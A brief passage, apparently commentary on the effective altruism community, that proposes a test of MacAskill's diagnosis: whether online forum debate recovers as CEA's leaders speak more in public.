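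MacAskill's diagnosis will look stronger if online debate recovers now that CEA's leaders are saying more in public. If they speak freely and debate on the forum still doesn't pick up, the people he wants back probably left for other reasons.
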